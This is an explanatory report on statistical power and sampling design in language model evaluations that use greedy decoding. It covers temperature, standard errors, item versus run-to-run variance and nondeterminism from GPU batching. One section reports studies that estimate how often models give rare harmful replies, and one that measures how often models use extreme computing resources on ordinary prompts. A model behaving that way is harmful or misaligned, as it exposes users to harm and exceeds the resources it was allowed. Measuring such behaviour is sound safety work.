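# Statistical Power and Sampling Design in Language Model Experiments with Deterministic Decoding

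## Greedy decoding and the statistical terms needed

To measure what a large language model can do or how it tends to behave, researchers write a set of questions, send each one to the model, score the replies and average the scores. When they compare two models, or one model under two sets of instructions, they must decide whether the gap between the two averages reflects a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that such an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Sampling design is the choice of which questions to ask, how many, and in what wordings.

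Statistical power and sampling design come from sciences where measuring the same thing twice gives two slightly different numbers. Many language model experiments remove that variation by setting the model to choose the most probable next token at every step, so the same question should get the same answer each time. Judging such an experiment requires some knowledge of how a model picks its words and of eight statistical terms.

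### How a model picks the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the reply is complete.

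Temperature is a setting that acts between the logits and the pick. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a comparison of models at several temperatures, gives the standard formula for the probability of token $v$ at temperature $T$:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T=1$ the formula leaves the model's own probabilities alone. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits before the softmax, and a higher one narrows them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens are in play and that their logits are 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "Perhaps":

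| Temperature | Yes | No | Perhaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software skips it and picks the token with the largest logit. This is called greedy decoding because it picks the most probable next token at each step, even when a slightly less probable one would lead to a more probable sentence. It also discards the margin between the chosen token and the others, so the output is "Yes" whether "Yes" had a probability of 51% or 99%.

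### Why researchers set the temperature to zero

Researchers use greedy decoding partly to save money, since one run per question is enough if a second run would only copy the first. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, ran its grammar task once at temperature zero but three times at each model's default temperature. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) observe in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* that reporting a single result per benchmark has become standard, and they suspect the reasons are cost and computing time.

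Reproducibility is another reason to use greedy decoding. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, recommend a temperature of zero for problem-solving because it lets other laboratories repeat the work and did not reduce accuracy in their tests. They gave multiple-choice exams to nine models of the time, and scores stayed roughly level between temperatures 0 and 1. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that some models became less consistent as the temperature rose, but it recommends only that the temperature be 0.5 or below where reproducibility matters.

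On some tasks, however, raising the temperature lowers accuracy. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether tree-structured expressions stay intact when converted to another written form and back. With Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature zero to 13.9% at temperature 1. The paper justifies greedy decoding by its higher accuracy and by the absence of differences between random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a run's random draws). Those differences were small at every temperature, though, with a standard deviation below 1.5 percentage points.

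The second reason appeals most to experimenters, because without the random draw, whatever remains must come from the model and the question. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reran its main experiments at temperature zero for this purpose, "isolating the deterministic component of model behavior".

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) however advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make scores vary more from question to question. Replies also often differ even at temperature zero. Atil and colleagues saw accuracy differ by up to 15% between identical runs at that setting.

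The temperature setting is also disappearing from the newest commercial models. Google ignores it starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error in future generations. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject it too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before replying, is set to "none". OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models do not accept "none".

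*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, requested temperature zero on every call. Several open-weight families (models whose parameters anyone can download), including Gemma 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, applied this setting, as did Claude models in their non-thinking mode. OpenAI's reasoning models did not, and the gateway that relayed the calls dropped the setting without a warning. The author confirmed this by requesting a temperature of 1.5 from GPT-5.5, which the gateway also accepted. For recent commercial models, "temperature 0" in a methods section therefore records the setting the researcher requested, which may not be the one the server used.

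### One small experiment, taken apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding the sentence "Check your answer before replying" to a prompt makes a model more accurate on yes/no questions about geography. She writes 100 questions and asks the model each one under two conditions, with the sentence and without it. All figures for this experiment are invented.

Each question is an item, for instance "Is Quito south of the equator?" The wording and format around it are the template. The same item can go into different templates, such as "Question: … Answer yes or no" or "Reply to the following with a single word". The prompt is the complete text the model receives, consisting of the item in its template, any system instruction (standing text ahead of the question) and any worked examples.

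An ordering is one arrangement of the parts of a prompt whose sequence can vary. For example, the template can offer "yes or no" or "no or yes", and worked examples can come in any sequence. A repeat run is another run of the same model on exactly the same prompt.

With 100 items, two conditions, three templates, two orderings and five repeat runs, the researcher collects 6,000 replies. These replies come from only 1,200 distinct prompts, which are built from just 100 questions about geography. A careless researcher could report any of the three figures as the sample size.

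Renze and Guven ran an experiment with a similar design. They gave GPT-3.5 their smaller exam, which had 100 questions, under five system prompts, each with one worked example. The model attempted every question ten times at each temperature. On two sections of their larger exam, the results at temperature zero looked unusual compared with those at other temperatures. They traced this to "all-or-nothing behavior", meaning that the model tended to answer a question correctly on every attempt or incorrectly on every attempt. From 0.1 upward the attempts were more mixed, but the average over all questions hardly changed.

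### The eight terms

For the arithmetic, one template, one ordering and one run are enough. This gives 200 replies, because each of the 100 items is run with and without the extra sentence. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The model gets 70 items right without the extra sentence and 78 with it.

The **mean** is the sum of the scores divided by their number: 0.70 in the plain condition and 0.78 with the extra sentence.

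The **standard deviation** measures how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. In the plain condition 70 scores lie 0.30 above the mean and 30 lie 0.70 below it. Squaring those distances, averaging the squares and taking the root gives $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2} = \sqrt{0.21}$, or about 0.46. (Statistical software divides by 99 instead of 100 when it averages, which changes nothing visible here.)

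The **standard error** measures how far the mean itself would typically land from the true value if the researcher drew another 100 questions of the same kind. For independent items it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number:

$$SE = \frac{SD}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.46}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.046$$

That is 4.6 percentage points.

People often confuse these two quantities, which here differ by a factor of ten. The standard deviation measures how much the model's results vary from question to question, and adding questions does not reduce that variation. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks as questions are added. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation would still be about 0.46, but the standard error would fall to 0.0046, less than half a percentage point. Readers therefore can't interpret a result printed as "70 ± 5" unless the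 author says which of the two the 5 is. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath every mean, next to the number of questions. He complains that the field tends to put the highest score in bold without reporting its uncertainty.

A **confidence interval** is a range around the sample mean, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, so the interval for the plain condition is 70% ± 9 points, or 61% to 79%. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew their own 100 questions and built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true mean.

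The researcher cares about the gap, though, and because both conditions used the same items, she can make a paired comparison, item by item. Suppose the model is right both times on 64 items and wrong both times on 16. The extra sentence turns 14 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones. The score changes on 20 of the 100 items, so the flip probability is 20%, and the mean gain is 8 points. Scoring each item's change as +1, 0 or −1 gives a standard deviation of 0.44 and a standard error of 4.4 points. The interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +17 points, which just includes zero.

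The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true effect. If the extra sentence made no difference on average, each of the 20 changed items would be as likely to have changed for the worse as for the better, like a fair coin toss. Twenty fair coins split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time, so $p = 0.12$. A common shortcut is to divide the gap by its standard error (8/4.4, or 1.8) and look the result up on the bell curve, which gives 0.07. The coin-toss calculation is safer with so few changed items. Readers often mistake a p-value for the probability that the sentence makes no difference.

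Researchers conventionally report an effect when $p$ is below 0.05. A **false positive** is a reported effect that does not exist, and the threshold sets the false positive rate. If the extra sentence did nothing, roughly 5 in 100 experiments of this design would still show a gap of about 9 points or more in either direction.

**Power** concerns the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. Suppose the sentence truly raises accuracy by 5 points. With 100 items and a 20% flip probability, the experiment would reach the 0.05 threshold only about 20% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher might report that checking does not help.

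The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For these 100 items it is about 12 points. The researcher could have calculated this from a guess at the flip probability before running the experiment, and then considered whether one sentence was likely to have an effect that large.

All of these figures except the two means are based on the idea that the 70 could have come out differently. With greedy decoding, she will get 70 every time she reruns the plain condition, with the same 30 questions wrong. *AgentCity* (2026), a study of rules for economies of AI agents, avoided temperature zero out of concern that ten runs would then amount to an effective sample size of one, "rendering variance estimates meaningless". It set the temperature to 0.1 so that the runs would differ. Yet the formula for the standard error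 does not include temperature, so it still gives 4.6 points. What uncertainty does the standard error measure if the answers never change?

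## What variance means when the output is fixed

When the output is fixed, variance measures the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Greedy decoding fixes the model's answer to each question, but a model that scores 70 on one set of 100 questions might score 66 or 73 on another.

### Variance between items and within them

Statisticians separate these two sources of variation with the law of total variance. Draw an item at random, ask it once and call the score $s$. Let $x_i$ be the model's expected score on item $i$, meaning its average over endless repeat runs, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of single scores around that average. Then

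$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the item variance, which is large when the model finds some questions much easier than others. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the run-to-run variance, averaged over the items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data variance and prediction variance. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, work out what they do to the mean of $n$ items with $k$ runs each:

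$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{nk}$$

Extra items reduce both parts of this sum, while extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part.

For right-or-wrong scores, the mean $\mu$ determines the total variance. If the model gets item $i$ right with probability $p_i$, then $\sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$, and item variance and run-to-run variance add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so for a given mean only the split between them can differ.

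In an invented example using the geography test, the model at temperature 1 answers each of 70 questions correctly 80% of the time and each of the other 30 correctly 40% of the time. Its mean is 68%, and its total variance is 0.218, made up of 0.034 item variance and 0.184 run-to-run variance. At temperature zero, the model gets the 70 right every time and the 30 wrong every time. The run-to-run variance falls to zero, but the item variance rises to $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, almost offsetting the drop. The researcher's standard error of 4.6 points comes entirely from item variance.

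Real tests also differ in how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical work at the US standards institute, covers two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more, and their performance differed less from question to question. Greedy decoding would suppress the inconsistency on both tasks and leave the differences between questions.

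In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, model B gets 52, and each would give exactly the same answers again. If A has an even chance of being right on any freshly drawn question, its count over 100 questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$, so a gap of two is ordinary between equally able models. A paired comparison would not establish that B is better either. Even if B got right everything that A did and two more, the models would differ on only two questions, and if they were equally able, both of those questions would favor the same model half the time.

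### These prompts, or prompts like them

Whether a deterministic score has sampling error depends on what it is meant to describe. NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the exact questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the broader universe of similar questions. A deterministic score measures benchmark accuracy without sampling error because it covers every question in the test. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the same score has the usual standard error because the $n$ questions are a sample from that universe.

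Sometimes only the exact questions tested matter. Wang gives the examples of a driving test with a published question list and important open problems, where a single solution is valuable however the model performs on other questions. Similarly, a software team checking that an update has not broken 200 known prompts cares about those 200 in particular. Even Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), who argue against deterministic inference in *Stochastic CHAOS*, accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and regression testing.

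The machine learning researcher Ben Recht would extend this attitude to many small benchmarks. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he mocks an instruction on the NeurIPS conference checklist, in place since 2024, for authors to state what source of variability their error bars capture. For the AIME mathematics benchmark, which has only 15 questions, he advises, "Just look at the answers!" He considers it interesting in itself if a machine can solve even one question.

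Recht is right about claims that a model can do something at all, because one correct solution establishes that if the model did not memorise it. But the advice doesn't help a reader decide whether a model with nine correct answers is better at mathematics than one with seven. The line Recht mocks is also useful with greedy decoding, because an error bar over repeat runs would have zero length, while one over items could be wide.

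Most published conclusions concern a wider population. The geography researcher wants to know whether "Check your answer before replying" helps on questions of this kind, not just on the one about Quito. If she would accept another laboratory's experiment as a replication even though it used 100 new questions of the same kind, her target is the population and she needs the standard error.

Most benchmarks are not random samples from any population. Miller describes the population behind the formula as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. In practice, people write the questions or collect them from exams, and their habits shape the set. The formula gives the uncertainty for independent random draws, so the real uncertainty about other questions is probably larger.

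NIST compared benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy using 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the confidence intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population of questions. Authors can also overstate uncertainty by using the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ as the standard error for benchmark accuracy. The resulting intervals are too wide, and when answers are truly deterministic, the correct interval has zero width.

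The decoding setting is part of what an experiment estimates. According to *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026), choosing a temperature effectively means choosing a different language model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, explains that adding items, wordings or runs averages out the variation they cause, but adding data at one temperature does not average out the effect of choosing that temperature. Ten thousand greedy answers can precisely estimate how a model behaves at temperature zero and still be misleading about the sampled replies that users receive.

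### Miller's argument against lowering the temperature

Miller uses two short calculations to show why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers each item on a true/false test with a single token. At temperature 1, its probability $p$ of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across items, so the mean score is 1/2. The item variance is the variance of $p$, which is 1/12. The run-to-run variance is the average of $p(1-p)$, or $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. The total variance is therefore 1/4.

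At temperature zero, the model is right on every item where $p$ was above 1/2 and wrong on every item where it was below, so half the items score 1 and half score 0. The mean is still 1/2 and the run-to-run variance is gone, but the variance between items has tripled from 1/12 to 1/4.

One sampled answer per item also had a total variance of 1/4, so greedy decoding does not reduce the variance. It also rules out reducing the variance by averaging several sampled answers to each item.

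| Answers per item | Variance of an item's average score | Standard error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sampled | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| 2 sampled | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
| 4 sampled | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| 6 sampled | 1/9 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited sampled | 1/12 | 2.9 points |
| Greedy, any number | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

To reach 2.9 points with greedy decoding, the researcher would need 300 items instead of 100.

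In Miller's other calculation, the probabilities run evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the model does better than chance on most items. The mean at temperature 1 is 2/3. Three quarters of the range lies above 1/2, so the greedy mean is 3/4. The item variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Greedy decoding is still slightly more precise here than one sampled answer per item, which has a total variance of 2/9. With 100 items, the standard error is 4.3 points for greedy decoding and 4.7 for sampling. But the greedy score is on average 8 points above the model's accuracy at temperature 1, and adding items would only make the researcher more certain of that wrong value.

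Real models are not spread so evenly, but measurements show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning questions. Its greedy score was 49.7%, with a standard error of 1.82 points. Averaging 50 sampled answers per question at temperature 0.7 gave 50.8%, with a standard error of 0.91 points. The means are close, but the greedy standard error is twice as large, so greedy decoding would need about four times as many questions for the same precision. On a coding benchmark, Wang found that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the noise from sampling answers and increased the noise from sampling questions, leaving the total about the same.

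These objections to greedy decoding don't apply when temperature zero is the setting of interest, an exception Miller allows. There is also a good argument for using it to compare differently trained versions of one model. Some training methods make a model's probabilities more or less concentrated, which has much the same effect as changing the temperature. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that a researcher who samples both versions at temperature 0.8 confuses this effect with a change in which tokens the model favors. Greedy scores avoid this problem because rescaling the logits never changes which token ranks first.

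### Behaviours that greedy decoding hides

Rounding probabilities to 0 or 1 distorts the result more when the question is how often a model does something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model answers "Yes" to a dangerous request with probability 0.49 and another does so with probability 0.01, and that both otherwise answer "No". Under greedy decoding, both answer "No" every time, so a researcher records "never" for both. She would have recorded "always" for the first model if its probability had been 0.51. If 1,000 users each got one sampled reply, about 490 would receive a "Yes" from the first model and about 10 from the second.

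Testing more prompts helps reveal a behaviour only if its probability exceeds one half on some of them. That may happen if the probability is usually around 0.49, but a behaviour with a probability near 0.01 on every prompt will not appear however many prompts the researcher tests.

Longer replies have no clean threshold at one half, because choosing the most likely token at each step can produce an atypical reply. In one example from *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Qwen2-7B solved a school mathematics problem about karate lessons under greedy decoding but got it wrong in 89% of 128 sampled attempts.

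*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a single greedy reply can fail to reveal. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and had another model judge the replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate under greedy decoding, but their rates differed by ten percentage points after sampling.

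Those pairs of percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a request counts if even one of its 10,000 replies is harmful. They also depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests with only harmless replies would still be counted. Still, a greedy test cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one in a thousand, and at a million queries a day, even a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about once a day.

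Brute-force sampling requires a great many samples for behaviours this rare. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become common, and sample from the altered model. They then weight each reply by how probable it was under the original model relative to the altered one, which corrects for the alteration. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem without that access, and estimates how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources when responding to ordinary prompts.

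*Stochastic CHAOS* makes a general case against deterministic inference. Joshi and colleagues argue that a single fixed output per prompt hides rare jailbreaks and policy violations, as well as abilities that appear only in some attempts. The evidence on rare harms supports them, but their objection to determinism is too broad, because software can draw random tokens from a recorded seed and reproduce the same thousand varied replies later. Researchers miss the rare behaviour because they look at only one reply per prompt, and they would miss most of it with a single sampled reply too.

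### Reading the probabilities directly

If the model's probabilities are available, a researcher can avoid both the random draw and the rounding. She writes the prompt so that the model answers in its first token, and uses the probability of the relevant token as the score. An item with a probability of 0.49 then scores 0.49 from one run. Miller recommends this method wherever possible. In the evenly spread example, it leaves only the item variance of 1/12, so one run per item is as precise as unlimited sampled answers.

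The method works only if a token identifies the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), a paper on simulating survey respondents with language models, describes adding up the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same option, such as "donald" and "Tru" in a question about a US election. Many providers return probabilities for only the top few tokens, so the probability of an option may be missing. Researchers who run the model themselves can restrict it to the permitted options.

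A model may also begin with "My answer is", so that the first-token probabilities describe the opening of a sentence rather than the answer itself. Supplying that opening in the prompt and measuring the next token can help. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared first-token probabilities with repeated generation on its own survey questions. It warns that such a check does not make the two methods interchangeable for open-ended answers or complex reasoning.

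When a model reasons before it answers, the final token's probability depends on the reasoning it has just written. A different chain of reasoning could lead to a different probability, so reading the probability from one run doesn't remove the run-to-run variance. Behaviours in free text, such as flattery, are also difficult to measure this way because too many different replies would count as flattery to add up all their probabilities. In both cases, Miller recommends sampling each item enough times that the run-to-run variance of its average score is small compared with the item variance.

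### How far greedy and sampled scores differ

The effect of the decoding method on the average score depends on the task and the model. Song and colleagues compared greedy scores with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1. Greedy decoding did better on most benchmarks, and its lead was largest in writing code. The differences were small on multiple-choice questions, where there are few possible answers. The decoding method could also reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but lost 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

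Those models are now old, but the results showed that the two settings cannot be assumed to give the same results. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gaps, in both directions, at temperature 0.7. By 2026, small reasoning models were showing large gaps for a new reason. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) tested such models on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Greedy | Sampled average | Sampling temperature | Source |
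|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, code (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 31.8% | 1.0 | Song and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 72.0% | 1.0 | Song and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo, multiple choice (MMLU-Redux) | 82.6% | 82.4% | 1.0 | Song and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions (IFEval) | 74.5% | 71.1% | 0.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning (MuSR) | 24.8% | 29.0% | 0.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
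| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | 61.7% | 73.3% | 0.6 | *Beyond Sharpening* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 12.7% | 31.5% | 0.6 | *Beyond Sharpening* |

The mathematics models do badly under greedy decoding because they easily fall into loops or reach the length limit. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* that 26–32% of greedy attempts failed to finish within the limit, and most of these repeated the same string of words. A greedy score for such a model therefore partly measures how often it gets stuck. The training method in *Beyond Sharpening* beat a standard one by 5.2 to 7.0 points under greedy decoding, but the two were within half a point of each other in a test at temperature 0.6 that forced an answer at the length limit.

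Greedy decoding still does better on short, closed answers. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model, scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with greedy decoding and less with every sampling method. This is expected if the model's probabilities are roughly right, because always choosing the most likely answer is then correct more often than sampling.

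That argument does not apply to opinion questions, which have no right answer. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four models questions from the World Values Survey and measured how far their answers were from the average American answers, using mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Mistral model that explained itself before answering, the difference was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The British and American averages differ by 0.009, and the German and Iranian averages by 0.069. The model therefore looks close to American opinion with sampling, but greedy decoding puts it further away than any two human populations in the study are from each other. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers.

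Among stronger recent models, average performance may change very little with temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 models on writing code that builds three-dimensional objects, using three random seeds at each temperature. Results for the Pro and Flash versions were indistinguishable at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0, while the smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. At temperature 0 the seeds should have made no difference, and the final outputs were nearly identical, but the reasoning that led to them differed more.

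## Why repeated runs at temperature zero still differ

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, yet models often reply differently when given the same prompt twice at temperature zero. In open models, where engineers can inspect every step, they have traced most of this variation to rounding. Replies from hosted models can also differ because the provider has changed the prompt or the model without telling the user.

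### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store most values to a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and then loses the second 4 the same way, for a total of 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which have about the same precision, and each logit is the result of a very long chain of additions.

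Rounding explains why the order of the additions matters, but not why the order changes. The small programs that do this arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU), called kernels, normally add in a fixed order for an input of a given size. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. His *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows that a common theory about the changing order is mostly wrong. According to that theory, the order changes because the GPU's many cores work in parallel and whichever core finishes first adds its number first.

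A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, so the batch size varies with the number of requests. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the subtotals. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that the result for one request can depend on how many others share the batch.

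*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model's computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. Users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draws.

A different last digit usually has no effect on the text, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But if two tokens nearly tie, the difference can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes. The model then computes every later token from a different text, and the two replies may never converge.

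Horace He measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 began "Queens, New York" and 8 began "New York City". Those 8 completions can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so at least 72 came from the other 992 completions, which must have diverged at later near-ties. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

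### The cost of exact repeatability

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some ways of keeping every GPU core busy. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B, running on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The standard version took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard. He had put little effort into optimising the kernels, which the company released with a demonstration of a deterministic mode for vLLM.

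Engineers have since found another way to limit the overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems reproducible, describes a project called LLM-42 that keeps the fast kernels, verifies the tokens they produce, and rolls back where the check fails. It does this only for requests that need determinism, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. The paper considers exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem", but researchers cannot assume that their software provides it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) warns that the same prompt can still produce different text when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch.

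For a small experiment, turning off the usual speed optimisations may be enough to make output deterministic. Atil and colleagues got deterministic output this way when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs. Deterministic output on one set-up doesn't guarantee the same output on another, because a different GPU model or software version may round differently. According to earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), higher-precision numbers also make results more stable.

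### How far scores move

A changed text often leaves the score alone. Atil and colleagues sent the same questions to five models ten times each, and counted how often all ten texts matched and how often all ten final answers did. GPT-4o's results, with worked examples in the prompt, show how far apart the two counts can be:

| Task | Questions with ten identical texts | Questions with ten identical answers |
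|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Spotting a humorous misspelling | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Agreement was lower where replies were longer. That fits the rounding explanation, because every additional token is another chance of a near-tie.

Changed answers can also cancel out in the average. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same command. The score flipped between right and wrong on about 330 questions (1.31%), but accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Switching to another inference program, a single GPU or an older type of GPU flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of the scores and moved accuracy by at most 0.14 points.

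Flips cancel less completely on smaller tests. If a flip is equally likely in either direction, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the flip probability and $n$ the number of items. With Kübler and colleagues' flip probability of 1.31%, that is 0.07 points for their 25,282 questions and 1.1 points for a test of 100. Even 1.1 points is well below the 4.6-point standard error from the geography researcher's choice of questions.

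The variation that Atil and colleagues found was much larger, with gaps of 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of ten runs on some tasks. Their tests had only 100 to 282 questions, and a gap between extremes is wider than the typical difference between two runs. As a rough guide, the range of ten draws from a bell curve is about three standard deviations, so a 15-point range suggests a standard deviation of around 5 points. That is as large as the sampling error from 100 questions. (The paper also reports gaps of about 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. No run scored that well or that badly: these figures take the best or worst of the ten answers to each question separately.)

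Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so small differences have many chances to grow. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) on numerical precision and hardware, in which reasoning models' accuracy differed by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 showed no sign of run-to-run variance on multiple-choice questions with its reasoning switched off. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran three tests twice a day for a week at temperature zero, and each test's two daily scores matched in all 21 pairs. A researcher therefore can't rely on a figure for run-to-run variance from another model or task.

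Scoring by token probabilities instead of by the chosen token makes these differences matter less. A rounding error that moves the probability of "Yes" from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses a greedy answer but changes a probability score by only 0.002. *Beyond Reproducibility* studies shifts in the token probabilities and notes that they may also affect results at temperatures above zero.

### Hidden dates and silent updates

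In all of these comparisons except the one across days, the model received the same prompt each time. But some chat templates and hosted services insert the current date into the system prompt, which changes the prompt without the user's knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied this by giving nine open models the same questions under each date in 2024 and keeping everything else fixed and deterministic. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date.

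| Task | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three tests) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

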